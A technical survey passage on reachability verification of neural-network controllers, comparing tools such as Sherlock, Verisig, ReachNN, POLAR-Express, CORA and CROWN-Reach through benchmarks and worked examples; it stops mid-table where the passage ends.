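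Sherlock therefore puts a piecewise-linear function f between the two. To build f, it picks a point, takes the tangent to q there, and enlarges a box around the point for as long as the tangent stays within a tolerance ε of q. It then picks a point outside the box and repeats until the boxes cover the set. For the quadratic in the table and a tolerance of 0.01, each tangent stays within the tolerance over an interval about 0.29 long, so seven tangents cover [−1, 1].

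Both F and f are piecewise linear, so the range analysis from 2017 can bound the difference between them. The total error follows from

|F − q| ≤ |F − f| + |f − q|,

where the second term is at most ε. The weakest part of this guarantee is numerical. The tool bounds the second term with interval software that accounts for rounding, but an ordinary MILP solver works only to within a small tolerance, and its bound on the first term inherits that tolerance.

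On TORA's initial set, which is 0.1 wide in each direction, the fitted polynomial is almost linear:

u ≈ 0.62 + 1.01x₁ + 0.54x₂ − 0.69x₃ − 2.1x₄.

The quadratic coefficients are all below 0.001, and the error is at most 0.018, so the error interval is 0.036 wide. The linear part varies by about 0.43 over this set, so a tool that kept only the output range would treat about twelve times as much of the input as unknown.

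### The benchmarks of 2019

Dutta and colleagues tested the method with quadratic fits on ten plants, each with two to four state variables and a small disturbance that could change over time. They ran the tests on a laptop.

| Benchmark | State variables | Neurons (layers) | Horizon | Largest error of the fit | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 56 (5) | 6 s | 0.66 | 6.5 s |
| 2 | 2 | 156 (6) | 10 s | 0.2 | 46 s |
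| 3 | 2 | 56 (5) | 10 s | 0.019 | 40 s |
| 4 | 3 | 156 (6) | 10 s | 0.037 | 22 s |
| 5 | 3 | 156 (6) | 10 s | 0.00007 | 20 s |
| 6 | 3 | 106 (5) | 10 s | 0.027 | 15 s |
| 7 | 3 | 500 (2) | 10 s | 0.012 | 57 s |
| 8 | 4 | 106 (5) | 5 s | 0.06 | 13 s |
| 9 (TORA) | 4 | 300 (3) | 20 s | 0.068 | 37 s |
| 10 (Unicycle) | 4 | 500 (1) | 10 s | 0.02 | 1,081 s |

Combining Flow* with output ranges failed on all ten. The stated requirement was that every state variable stay between −2 and 2. Unicycle starts at a position of about 9.5, so that requirement cannot be right for it, and its row shows only that the tool computed enclosures for the full ten seconds.

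Sherlock's run times depend on the plant as much as on the network. Benchmarks 7 and 10 (Unicycle) both have controllers with 500 neurons. Bounding the error of the fit took 93 percent of the time in benchmark 7 but less than 1 percent in Unicycle. Flow* took 98 percent of the time in Unicycle, so a smaller controller would have made it hardly any faster.

The first competition for control loops, also in 2019, gave an outside check on some of these results. Sherlock verified four of the five benchmarks (Manzanas Lopez, Musau and colleagues, 2019, *ARCH-COMP19 Category Report*), taking 19 seconds on TORA and 329 on Unicycle. For the car with adaptive cruise control, a straight-line fit with an error of at most 0.12 was enough, and the run took about 4 seconds. That run covered lead-car positions from 90 to 91 instead of 90 to 110, and Manzanas Lopez and colleagues suggest covering the rest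 in pieces. With pieces of the same width, the full range would take 20 runs and about 80 seconds.

The other two entrants, NNV and Verisig, each had results for only two of the five benchmarks. But three of the five came from Sherlock's developers, and one of NNV's missing results was due to it not yet accepting more than one control input.

Sherlock had no result for CartPole, whose controller pushes the cart with a force of either −10 or 10. No polynomial can approximate such a jump closely. Wherever the set of states contains the switching point, the error interval around the polynomial would have to reach about 10 in each direction, which is no narrower than the controller's output range.

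### Large sets, many variables and other activation functions

The error of the fit grows with the set. For ReLU on [−1, 1] the best line is off by up to 0.25, and on [−0.5, 0.5] by up to 0.125. On [0, 1] the line fits exactly, because ReLU's corner at 0 lies at the edge of the interval. A large initial set therefore needs splitting or a higher-degree polynomial. The set can also grow later in a run, if trajectories move apart before they come together again. The fit then gets worse, and the larger error makes the set grow further. Dutta and colleagues say that their method may not control this growth, and that splitting, their remedy, can take a lot of computation for large models. Halving the set in each direction gives 16 pieces for four state variables and 131,072 for 17.

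More variables also make each fit take more computation. A full quadratic polynomial has 15 coefficients in four variables and 171 in 17, and a cubic in 17 variables has 1,140. The fit requires at least as many sample points as coefficients, and the number of boxes for the piecewise-linear function also grows. Sherlock limits this number by writing the polynomial as a sum of parts that each contain only two or three variables.

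Sources disagree on how many variables the method can handle. Wang and colleagues write that methods of this type cannot go beyond "a few dimensions" because they have to sample the input space, but Dutta and colleagues computed flowpipes for a quadrotor with 17 state variables over ten seconds. The quadrotor is an easier test than it sounds because its initial set is at most 0.01 wide, eight of the variables start at a single value, and the network's output enters only the equation for vertical acceleration. Dutta and colleagues give neither the run time nor the size of the network. The example shows that the method can handle 17 variables when the initial set is tiny, but it does not answer Wang and colleagues' objection for larger initial sets.

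Sherlock is restricted to ReLU because of the MILP that bounds the error; the least-squares fit would work for any activation function. Dutta, Jha and colleagues describe the piecewise-linear workaround for sigmoid and tanh mentioned in the previous section, with three or more pieces per neuron, in *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks*. In the 2019 competition report, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues still wrote that Sherlock could effectively analyse only ReLU and linear activations. Later tools kept the polynomial with an error interval but replaced the MILP, either with Bernstein polynomials or by passing Taylor models through the network layer by layer.

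### Is Sherlock still maintained?

There is little sign that Sherlock is still in use. It was not among the seven tools that Wang and colleagues compared in 2023, or the four in the 2026 competition. The code is public on GitHub under the account souradeep-111, where it is described as a tool for computing the output range of ReLU networks, and the 2019 closed-loop benchmarks are listed separately. Anyone who wants to use Sherlock today should first check when the code was last changed, and should expect to need a licence for Gurobi, the commercial MILP solver that the 2017 version relied on.

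## Sigmoid and tanh controllers: Verisig

Verisig, a tool from the University of Pennsylvania, accepts only smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh, whereas Sherlock requires ReLU. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2019) rewrites each neuron as a differential equation so that Flow* can analyse the controller and the plant together.

### A neuron as a differential equation

The slope of the sigmoid depends only on the sigmoid's own value: σ′ = σ(1 − σ). To use this, fix a neuron's input x and let an artificial time t run from 0 to 1. For g(t) = σ(tx), the chain rule gives

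dg/dt = x·g(1 − g), with g(0) = 0.5 and g(1) = σ(x).

A tool can therefore evaluate the neuron by starting at 0.5 and following this equation for one unit of time. For x = 2:

| t | g | Rate of change, 2g(1 − g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 0.622 | 0.470 |
| 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.393 |
| 0.75 | 0.818 | 0.298 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.210 |

The rate averages about 0.381, which takes g from 0.5 to 0.881. The formula 1/(1 + e⁻²) also gives 0.881. For tanh, g(t) = tanh(tx) satisfies dg/dt = x(1 − g²). It starts at 0 and, with x = 2, ends near 0.964.

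In verification, x ranges over a set. Flow* treats x as a state variable that never changes and encloses g(1) in a Taylor model. If x is a polynomial in the plant's starting state, then so is the polynomial part of the neuron's output, which preserves the dependence between state and input.

### Layers as modes of a hybrid system

A *hybrid system* moves continuously according to one set of equations, called a *mode*, until a condition triggers a jump. The jump can change the variables and switch to another mode. Verisig gives each layer of the network its own mode, and two variables to each neuron in a layer, one for its input x and one for g. In every control period, the combined system goes through these steps:

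1. When the controller is due to act, the plant's clock stops and its variables freeze.
2. A jump computes the weighted sums for the first layer, stores them as the inputs x, and sets every g to 0.5 (or 0 for tanh).
3. All neurons in the layer follow their equations for one unit of artificial time.
4. Another jump computes the next layer's weighted sums from the values of g and resets every g. Step 3 then repeats for that layer.
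5. After the last layer, a jump stores the network's output as the control input, and the plant's clock restarts.

Ivanov and colleagues illustrate the conversion with two inputs, one in [2, 3] and the other in [1, 2], and the output

u = 3σ(0.3y₁ + 0.2y₂ + 0.1) + 5σ(0.1y₁ + 0.5y₂ + 0.2).

All the weights are positive, so u ranges from about 5.69 at (2, 1) to about 6.49 at (3, 2). The exact reachable set of the hybrid system has the same range. The conversion adds no error, but Flow* adds some when it encloses the motion.

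The plant can also be a hybrid system, in discrete or continuous time. Because time does not advance for the plant during the network's steps, the proof assumes that the controller computes its output instantly.

### Which questions about sigmoid networks are decidable?

Ivanov and colleagues also asked whether an algorithm can always decide if every input in a given set produces an output with a given property. This question concerns a single pass through the network, not the control loop.

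For one hidden layer, a substitution removes the exponentials. With z = e^(−x), for example, σ(2x + b) becomes 1/(1 + e^(−b)z²). If e^(−b) is rational, the question contains only polynomials with rational coefficients, and Tarski's procedure can decide it. The theorem therefore requires e^b to be rational for the bias b of every hidden neuron, and sets a similar condition on the input bounds. The paper's abstract omits these conditions.

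The theorem applies to a network as stored only if all its biases are zero, because computers store biases as rational numbers and e raised to a nonzero rational power is always irrational. Ivanov and colleagues call the conditions mild because tiny changes to the parameters can satisfy them, but the theorem then applies to the slightly altered network.

With more hidden layers, the exponentials remain, because the output of one sigmoid goes into the exponent of the next. The problem is then decidable if *Schanuel's conjecture*, an unproven statement in number theory about numbers and their exponentials, is true. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (2023) shows that an algorithm that solves the problem for all networks with sigmoid, tanh and ReLU would also decide every statement about real numbers with exponentiation. Whether such an algorithm exists is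 an open problem.

The decidability result for one hidden layer does not extend to two control periods of the loop, because they nest one sigmoid inside another. Reachability over unlimited time is undecidable for ReLU loops, as described earlier. Verisig uses Flow* instead of the decision procedure, and Flow* computes over-approximations and can return "unknown".

### Mountain Car and a quadrotor

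In Mountain Car, a standard test for reinforcement learning, an underpowered car has to reverse up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb another. It earns 100 points for reaching the goal and loses 0.1u² at each step, where u is the control input. Developers usually consider the task solved when the average score over 100 random runs is at least 90. Ivanov and colleagues tried to prove a score of at least 90 from every starting position between −0.6 and −0.4.

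The controller had two hidden layers of 16 sigmoid neurons. Verisig verified 12 of 13 pieces of the initial set in 8 to 24 minutes each, about three hours in total. It failed to verify the piece from −0.6 to −0.59, and a simulation started at −0.6 then scored only 88. An average over random runs could easily have hidden this low score, because the piece makes up only a twentieth of the range.

The other test was a quadrotor that had to stay within 0.32 metres of a planned path for 30 control steps. Its controller had two layers of 20 tanh neurons and chose among eight actions. When the set of states allowed more than one action, Flow* had to follow each action separately. Verisig verified all 16 pieces, taking 11 to 59 minutes for each.

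### A Taylor series for each neuron

Integrating every neuron's equation is wasteful, because only the value at t = 1 matters. *Verifying the Safety of Autonomous Systems with Neural Network Controllers* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) replaces the integration with a Taylor series and a worst-case bound on its error.

For each neuron, the tool bounds the input z and expands the activation function around the midpoint c of that range. The paper's example has inputs between about 0.094 and 0.277, so c = 0.1854, and

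σ(z) ≈ 0.5462 + 0.2479(z − c) − 0.0115(z − c)².

Over this range, the absolute value of the third derivative of σ is at most 0.124 and z is within 0.0914 of c, so by Taylor's theorem the error is at most 0.124 × 0.0914³ / 6, or about 0.000016. The tool then substitutes its Taylor model of z into the series and passes the result to the next layer.

A high enough Taylor degree achieves any desired error only for narrow input ranges, though Ivanov and colleagues state this without the restriction. The Taylor series of tanh around 0 converges only for inputs within π/2 ≈ 1.57 of 0, so on [−2, 2] adding terms eventually makes the error worse. For a wide range, the remedy is to split the initial set.

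The new method proved the same requirements as the old one on four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Hidden layers | Original method, per piece | Taylor series, per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 2 × 16, sigmoid | mostly over 10 minutes | mostly about half a minute |
| Quadrotor | 2 × 20, tanh | 11 to 59 minutes (2019 paper) | faster, by a smaller factor |
| Adaptive cruise control | 3 × 20, tanh | over 9 hours | about 25 minutes |
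| Racing car | 2 × 64, tanh | over a day for some pieces | under an hour |

The cruise control proof divides the lead car's starting positions into 20 pieces, so it takes about eight hours of computing in total. Uncertainty about a car's speed enlarged the computed sets much more than uncertainty about its position, so an engineer who has to split the initial set would do better to start with the speeds.

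### Comparison with MILP and star sets

Ivanov and colleagues compared Verisig with a MILP that encloses each sigmoid between piecewise-linear bounds of about 100 pieces. They tested only the networks, without the plant. On small Mountain Car networks, the MILP was about as fast as Verisig's Taylor method, but it became slower by comparison as the networks or the input ranges grew. On the cruise-control network, the MILP took more than an hour in most cases, and they stopped some runs after 24 hours.

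They also report larger errors for the MILP, but they measured the two methods differently. They estimated how far the MILP's bounds exceeded the true output range, while for Verisig they used the width of the error interval, which leaves out any error added by bounding the polynomial.

The comparison with NNV covered the whole cruise-control loop. With settings chosen for similar run times, NNV's star-set method produced final sets two to three times as large as Verisig's, while Verisig took 50 to 100 percent longer per piece. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that NNV loses precision when it converts between the sets it uses for the network and those it uses for the plant. The controller used tanh, for which star sets are only approximate, so the result does not carry over to ReLU controllers.

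### A racing car that steers by LiDAR

The controllers so far take only a few numbers as input. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) tested Verisig on a small racing car whose controller reads LiDAR distances and returns a steering angle. The car starts within a 20-centimetre range in the middle of a hallway. It has to take a right-angled turn and stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds, or 70 control periods.

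Sun and colleagues had kept their robot's scanner at a fixed heading, which made each reading an affine function of position. The racing car turns, so each reading is a wall distance divided by the cosine of an angle. When a beam is almost parallel to a wall, a small uncertainty in the heading causes a large uncertainty in the reading. A beam near a corner may also hit either of two walls, and Verisig must follow each possibility as a separate path.

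The controllers were trained with two reinforcement-learning algorithms, DDPG and TD3. The starting range was split into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide, or narrower ones if the proof failed.

| Training | Hidden layers | Beams | Controllers verified | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 2 × 64 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.1 hours |
| DDPG | 2 × 128 | 21 | 0 of 3 | – |
| TD3 | 2 × 64 | 21 | 3 of 3 | 1.3 to 2.4 hours |
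| TD3 | 2 × 128 | 21 | 2 of 3 | 1.0 to 1.7 hours |
| TD3 | 2 × 64 | 41 | 98 of 100 pieces | 3.3 hours |
| TD3 | 2 × 128 | 41 | 0 of 1 | – |
| TD3 | 2 × 64 and 2 × 128 | 61 | 0 of 2 | – |

Ivanov and colleagues conclude that the state of the art could handle about 40 LiDAR beams, while a typical scan has 1,081. That estimate is slightly generous, because two of the 100 pieces in the 41-beam test did not finish within 24 hours. The network accounted for only about a tenth of the run time, and the plant and LiDAR model accounted for the rest.

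The paper then reports ten runs of a real car with each of the twelve 21-beam controllers. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. The seven verified controllers were safe in 91 percent of runs and the five unverified ones in 90 percent, so these figures do not support the paper's claim that the verification result is strongly correlated with safe performance.

With the reflective surfaces uncovered, only 76 runs were safe. One verified controller crashed in all ten runs and another in eight. The LiDAR model does not include reflected beams, which make a wall look like open space, so the proofs did not cover these crashes.

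### Verisig 2.0

When the Taylor method substitutes a Taylor model into the series, it multiplies the error interval by the range of the polynomial, which it bounds with a box. If the polynomial describes a slanted set, the box is too large and the error grows with every layer. *Verisig 2.0* (Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues, 2021) uses two techniques adapted from the analysis of differential equations to reduce this error.

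At every layer, *preconditioning* factors the linear part of the Taylor model into a rotation and a triangular matrix. The tool then applies the activation function in the rotated coordinates, where a box fits well, and substitutes the remaining part back in.

*Shrink wrapping* deals with error that has already built up. When the error interval exceeds one percent of the whole range, the tool replaces the Taylor model with a slightly larger box that has no error interval. The box discards relations between the variables, which also causes some wrapping, but the tool can again follow the whole set with polynomials.

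Verisig 2.0 also processes the neurons of a layer in parallel. The table compares it with the earlier Taylor version on some of its benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Hidden layers | Verisig 2.0, 40 cores | Verisig 2.0, 1 core | Earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant with three state variables | 3 × 100, sigmoid | 51 s | 196 s | 1,063 s |
| TORA | 3 × 20, sigmoid | 50 s | 83 s | 136 s |
| Adaptive cruise control | 3 × 20, tanh | 529 s | 1,512 s | unknown |
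| Mountain Car | 2 × 16, sigmoid | 48 s | 52 s | 33 s |
| Mountain Car | 2 × 200, sigmoid | 1,241 s | 4,311 s | unknown |
| Racing car, 21 beams | 2 × 64, tanh | 3,411 s | 3,654 s | 52,021 s |

Verisig 2.0 verified 16 of the 17 combinations of plant and controller, and the earlier version verified 11. NNV verified none of the 13 that it accepts. The earlier version's "unknown" for cruise control is consistent with its proof in the journal article, because the car now had to reach a small goal region instead of just keeping its distance.

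The reported speed-up of up to 21 times comes from the first row and compares 40 cores with one. On a single core, the speed-up in that row is about fivefold. The racing-car time for the earlier version is hard to reconcile with the journal article, which reported less than an hour per piece. The two tests may have used different controllers or pieces.

### What larger networks cost

Adding layers to a controller slows Verisig less than widening them. In tests with 2 to 10 layers, Ivanov and colleagues found that run time grew in proportion to the number of layers, because each layer repeats the same calculation. In tests with two layers of 100 to 1,000 neurons, it grew faster than the number of neurons. Two layers of 1,000 neurons have more than a million weights between them, which also take a lot of memory.

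The Mountain Car rows in the last table give verification times for a complete loop. Increasing each layer from 16 to 200 neurons, a factor of 12.5, multiplied the single-core time by 83. The larger network also made the error intervals grow faster.

Size is still a poor predictor of how long Verisig will take to verify a particular controller. In the racing-car study, Verisig needed less time for some networks with 128 neurons per layer than for any TD3 network with 64. Ivanov and colleagues explain that a large network with a smooth response can be easier to verify than a small one that reacts sharply to its inputs.

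### Why ReLU does not fit

The same substitution fails for ReLU. With g(t) = ReLU(tx), the rate of change is dg/dt = ReLU(x), so the equation already contains the value it is supposed to compute. A developer could create separate modes for positive and negative x, but every neuron whose input can have either sign could then double the number of paths. The Taylor version needs several derivatives over the whole input range, and ReLU has no derivative at 0.

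Ivanov and colleagues suggest approximating ReLU by a smooth function such as Swish, z·σ(z). Swish differs from ReLU by up to 0.28, and a sound proof would have to add this difference at every neuron. The steeper function z·σ(10z) cuts the difference to 0.028, but its third derivative is up to 100 times as large, which loosens the error bound for a second-degree Taylor approximation.

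## Tools that accept ReLU, sigmoid and tanh alike

Sherlock requires ReLU because it uses MILP, and Verisig requires smooth functions because it uses their derivatives. A tool avoids both restrictions if it relies only on properties that ReLU, sigmoid and tanh share. All three are continuous, none has a slope above 1, and two straight lines can enclose any of them over an interval. These tools differ in what they pass from the network to the plant, which affects the result more than the activation function does.

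### ReachNN: sampling the controller on a grid

Like Sherlock, ReachNN replaces the whole controller with a polynomial and an error interval in each control period. Huang, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *ReachNN*, use a *Bernstein polynomial*, which requires only the controller's outputs on a grid. For a controller κ with one input x between 0 and 1, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d is

B(x) = Σ κ(k/d) · C(d, k) · xᵏ(1 − x)ᵈ⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 0, 1, …, d,

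where C(d, k) is the binomial coefficient. The factors after κ(k/d) are never negative and always add up to 1, so B(x) is a weighted average of the sampled outputs. As d grows, the polynomial approaches any continuous function as closely as desired. The tool never looks at the activation functions to build it, so a network can mix several kinds.

For other intervals, the tool rescales the input. For ReLU on [−1, 1] and degree 2, the samples at −1, 0 and 1 are 0, 0 and 1, which give the polynomial (1 + x)²/4. The polynomial equals ReLU at both endpoints and is 0.25 too high at x = 0.

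With m inputs, the grid contains every combination of sample points, (d + 1)ᵐ in total. Degree 3 needs 4⁴ = 256 points for four inputs and 4¹² ≈ 16.8 million for twelve. The tool would have to run the network that many times in every control period, and the polynomial would have the same number of coefficients.

ReachNN builds the polynomial over a box around the current states, then evaluates it on the Taylor model of those states. As in Sherlock, this preserves the control input's dependence on the state, except in the error interval.

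### Bounding the error with a Lipschitz constant

If a function has a *Lipschitz constant* L, moving its input by a distance r changes its output by at most L·r. ReachNN computes a constant for each layer and multiplies them to get one for the whole network. For a ReLU or tanh layer, the norm of the weight matrix is a valid constant. For a sigmoid layer, a quarter of the norm is valid, because the sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4. The tool can often get a smaller constant by first bounding the neurons' inputs. For example, a sigmoid whose input stays between 2 and 3 has a slope of at most 0.105.

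Huang and colleagues derive two error bounds from L. The first follows from the theory of Bernstein polynomials and equals (L/2)·√(1/d₁ + … + 1/d_m)·w, where w is the longest side of the box and dᵢ is the polynomial's degree in variable i. For the second, the tool divides the box into small cells, finds the largest difference between the network and the polynomial at the cell centres, and adds L times the diagonal of a cell. The added term covers the rest of the box because every point is within half a diagonal of a centre, and over that distance the network and the polynomial can each change by at most L times half a diagonal.

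The two bounds differ widely on the small loop from the first section, x(k+1) = x(k) + 0.5u with u = −ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The degree-1 Bernstein polynomial uses the controller's outputs at x = −1 and x = 1, which are 1 and −1, and gives −x. This is exactly the controller's output, but the tool still has to prove that the error is small. Each of the two layers has norm √2, so L = 2, although the true Lipschitz constant is 1. The first bound gives an error of ±2, which is wider than the controller's whole output range. With 400 cells, the second gives ±0.01, so the next state lies in [−0.505, 0.505].

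The second bound is the practical choice, but it needs many more samples than the polynomial itself. In TORA with the small initial set, the box has sides of 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.02. If L were 1, an allowance of 0.001 for the cells would require 3.84 million cells (40 × 40 × 60 × 40). Halving the allowance would multiply that number by 16. Huang and colleagues name this sampling as the main reason ReachNN is slow.

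The ReachNN paper reports tests of the tool on six plants with two to four state variables, including TORA. ReachNN took 7 to 457 times as long as Sherlock on the six ReLU controllers, and 35 to 57 times as long as Verisig on the four sigmoid and tanh controllers that both ReachNN and Verisig verified. But it also verified two sigmoid controllers on which Verisig returned unknown, and four controllers with mixed activation functions, which neither Sherlock nor Verisig accepted. For one of these mixed controllers, the comparison method passed only intervals from the network to Flow*, and its reachable sets grew out of control after 25 of the 35 periods.

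### POLAR-Express: one neuron at a time

Each neuron applies its activation function to a single number, however many state variables the plant has. A Bernstein polynomial of degree 3 for one neuron therefore needs only four samples. A controller with 12 inputs and three layers of 64 neurons needs 768 samples in total, compared with 16.8 million for approximating the whole network at once.

POLAR-Express, the tool by Wang and colleagues, takes this route. It starts from a Taylor model of the current states and repeats the same steps for each layer:

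1. Compute each neuron's weighted sum, which is again a Taylor model.
2. Bound the range of that sum, and find a polynomial and an error interval for the activation function over the range.
3. Substitute the neuron's Taylor model into the polynomial, add the error interval, and pass the result to the next layer.

The network outputs the control input as another Taylor model in the starting state. The plant analysis also uses Taylor models, so the network and plant share one representation. Wang and colleagues call the result a *functional over-approximation*. An engineer can insert a particular starting state into the polynomial to get a box that contains the trajectory from that state, rather than only a set that contains all trajectories.

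Later versions of Verisig work similarly but need derivatives for their Taylor series. POLAR-Express can compute both a Taylor and a Bernstein polynomial and keep whichever leaves the smaller error after the substitution. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the polynomial with the larger error before substitution has the smaller error afterward. They report an almost twofold difference, but recomputing the example by hand gives less than 2 percent, so the choice may matter less than the example suggests.

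For sigmoid and tanh, POLAR-Express bounds the error of a Bernstein polynomial by sampling, as ReachNN does, but it samples along only one axis. It needs no samples for ReLU, because ReLU is convex. The Bernstein polynomial p therefore never falls below ReLU, and the gap between them is largest at zero, where it equals p(0). POLAR-Express lowers the polynomial by half that gap and uses ±p(0)/2 as the error interval. When the neuron's input stays on one side of zero, ReLU is linear and the tool uses the exact formula. On one benchmark with three layers of 100 ReLU neurons, POLAR-Express took 1.8 seconds, while its predecessor, POLAR, took 7.1 seconds and produced larger reachable sets.

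In the small loop, the polynomial for the first neuron at degree 2 is (1 + x)²/4 − 0.125, with an error of ±0.125. The second neuron has the same formula with −x in place of x. Subtracting the first from the second cancels the quadratic terms and leaves u = −x ± 0.25, so the next state lies in [−0.625, 0.625]. ReachNN's polynomial for the whole controller avoids this error, as Sherlock's fit does.

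The errors of separate neurons can also grow as they pass through the network. Suppose an error r between −0.1 and 0.1 enters two neurons of the next layer, both pass it on unchanged, and the layer after that subtracts one neuron's output from the other's. The error in the result is r − r = 0, but a tool that has already replaced r by an interval in each neuron gets ±0.2. POLAR-Express avoids this by using symbolic remainders, Flow*'s remedy for the wrapping effect, inside the network as well. Its run time therefore grows with the square of the number of layers instead of in proportion to it.

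### CORA and JuliaReach: zonotopes in the network

Because the coefficients of a zonotope range independently over [−1, 1], a tool can find its range in any direction by adding up absolute values, whereas a star set needs a linear program. The disadvantage is that a zonotope cannot hold the triangle that star sets use for an unstable ReLU, because the triangle's inequalities link its coefficients. It encloses the ReLU's graph in a parallelogram instead. On [−1, 1], the parallelogram lies between the lines 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, which gives

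ReLU(x) = 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25e, with a new coefficient e between −1 and 1.

The tool also uses two parallel lines for sigmoid and tanh, with a different slope and distance between them. Applying the parallelogram to both neurons of the small loop gives u = −x ± 0.5.

CORA uses *polynomial zonotopes*, which allow products of coefficients. With one coefficient a between −1 and 1, for example, a polynomial zonotope can exactly represent the points (a, a²), which form part of a parabola. An ordinary zonotope is convex, so it can only enclose this curve. According to Sasaki and colleagues, many operations on polynomial zonotopes take polynomial time, and CORA can automatically refine its enclosure of a neuron when the result is too loose.

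Raising the degree of the polynomial can tighten such an enclosure. On [−1, 1], the best quadratic for ReLU is 0.5x² + 0.5x + 0.0625, with an error of ±0.0625, a quarter of the best straight line's error. In the small loop, the two quadratic terms cancel again, so u = −x ± 0.125 and the next state lies in [−0.5625, 0.5625].

The cancellation works only if both neurons use the same coefficient for x. Since CORA also uses polynomial zonotopes for the plant, the control input can keep the coefficients of the state it came from, as with star sets. Wang and colleagues place CORA among the tools that only compute ranges because the coefficients of a polynomial zonotope aren't the variables of the starting state, so the final set does not show directly where a given starting state leads. This makes the result less informative, but CORA can still keep the link between state and input within a control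 period.

JuliaReach represents sets as ordinary zonotopes for the network and as Taylor models for the plant, so it has to convert them in each control period. To pass a set into the network, it must enclose any curved part of the Taylor model in a zonotope. If the conversion back no longer matches the coefficients of the input with those of the state, the plant receives little more than a range, and the dependency loss described in the first section returns. Wang and colleagues also count JuliaReach among the range tools.

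The conversion also lets the developers improve either half of the tool separately. The user mainly configures the plant half by setting an error tolerance and two limits on the degree of the Taylor polynomial, one for time and one for the state.

### Linear bound propagation

*Linear bound propagation* encloses the network's output between two linear functions of its input. Li and colleagues describe its building block, the *linear relaxation*. For each operation h in the network, the tool finds one linear function below h and another above it, both valid over the box of inputs that h can receive. A weighted sum is already linear, so its relaxation is exact and all the error comes from the activation functions.

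For an unstable ReLU with input z, the upper line is the top edge of the triangle relaxation. The lower line is αz, which is valid for any slope α between 0 and 1. To find an upper bound for the whole network, the tool works backwards from the output. It replaces each neuron with a positive weight by its upper line and each neuron with a negative weight by its lower line, until only the network's input remains. For a lower bound, it swaps the two lines.

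In the small loop with α = 0.5, ReLU(x) lies between 0.5x and 0.5x + 0.5, and ReLU(−x) lies between −0.5x and −0.5x + 0.5. Hence

- u ≤ −0.5x + (−0.5x + 0.5) = −x + 0.5;
- u ≥ −(0.5x + 0.5) − 0.5x = −x − 0.5.

The next state, x + 0.5u, is then within 0.25 of 0.5x and lies in [−0.75, 0.75]. This interval is looser than the exact answer, [−0.5, 0.5], which the triangle relaxation gave, but calculating it needs no solver. The calculation consists of matrix multiplications, which a graphics processor can do for thousands of boxes at once.

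The choice of α makes a large difference:

| Slope α of the lower lines | Bounds on u | Range of u alone | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5x ± 0.5 | [−1, 1] | [−1, 1] |
| 0.5 | −x ± 0.5 | [−1.5, 1.5] | [−0.75, 0.75] |
| 1 | −1.5x ± 0.5 | [−2, 2] | [−0.5, 0.5] |

The slope that gives the network's exact output range gives the loosest bound on the next state, which is exact only when the slope with the widest output range is used. α-CROWN, a refinement of CROWN, adjusts these slopes by optimisation. In a control loop, such a tool should optimise the bound on the plant's state, because the slopes that bound the controller's output most tightly may not bound the state most tightly.

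For discrete-time systems, Li and colleagues write the plant and controller as one function from the current state to the next and bound it directly with α,β-CROWN. This requires no conversion and preserves the link between input and state within each step. However, the result is a box, so repeating the calculation over several steps introduces the wrapping effect.

### CROWN-Reach: linear bounds joined to Taylor models

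CROWN-Reach extends linear bound propagation to continuous-time plants. It bounds the network with CROWN or α-CROWN on a GPU and the plant with Flow* on CPU cores. The network's bounds can be written as a linear function plus an interval, which is a simple case of the Taylor models that Flow* uses. CROWN-Reach can therefore insert the Taylor model of the states into the linear bounds and pass the result to Flow* as a function of the initial state. If the proof fails, it splits the initial set and analyses the pieces in parallel. It also simulates sampled initial states to look for violations.

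A test by Wang and colleagues suggests how much the insertion matters. They combined α,β-CROWN with Flow* in the simplest way, passing only the range of the control input to the plant. Of the 24 controllers for the six small plants, this combination returned unknown for 22 and disproved the requirement for the other two. It failed on all four TORA controllers, although Wang and colleagues describe α,β-CROWN itself as quite efficient. CROWN-Reach, which uses the same kind of network bounds and the same plant tool, verified all three of its TORA controllers in the 2026 competition. Faster hardware cannot fully explain the difference, since the earlier runs ended with sets that were too large rather than timing out.

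For now, engineers who want more detail about the algorithm will have to read the code. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025) said in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* that a paper on it was in preparation, and the 2026 report repeats this.

### immrax: one trajectory for the whole set

immrax also uses CROWN for the network, but inserts the bounds into the plant's differential equation. It builds an *embedding system*, whose state consists of the lower and upper ends of a box. A plant with n state variables becomes a system with 2n variables, and a single trajectory of the larger system encloses all trajectories of the original one.

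If the plant x′ = 0.5u uses the small loop's controller, and the controller reacts continuously, as immrax assumes, the state decays as x′ = −0.5x. When the current interval is [−a, a], its upper end can only move as fast as a state at x = a, so the tool has to bound the input from above only at that point. The linear bounds with α = 0.5 over this interval are −x ± 0.5a, so the input at x = a is at most −a + 0.5a = −0.5a. The upper end therefore falls at a rate of at least 0.25a.

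| What the tool knows about u | Equation for a | Half-width at t = 1, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The exact formula, −x | a′ = −0.5a | 0.61 |
| Linear bounds, −x ± 0.5a | a′ = −0.25a | 0.78 |
| The range, [−a, a] | a′ = 0.5a | 1.65 |

With linear bounds the interval shrinks, though somewhat more slowly than it should, while using the range alone makes it grow. Jafarpour and colleagues described this same effect as treating the controller as an adversary.

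A box still overestimates the reachable set when the true set rotates. For the 2026 competition, immrax therefore had a second algorithm, which tracks a polytope described by inequalities and linearises the system around a central trajectory. It uses CROWN with the same slope for the lower and upper bounds, so one linear formula plus an interval bounds the controller's output. immrax runs on GPUs, and developers can differentiate through the whole calculation to train a controller that is easier to verify.

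### What each tool passes to the plant

| Tool | Network | Plant | Dependence of input on state |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReachNN | one polynomial for the whole network, plus an interval | Taylor models | polynomial; lost in the interval |
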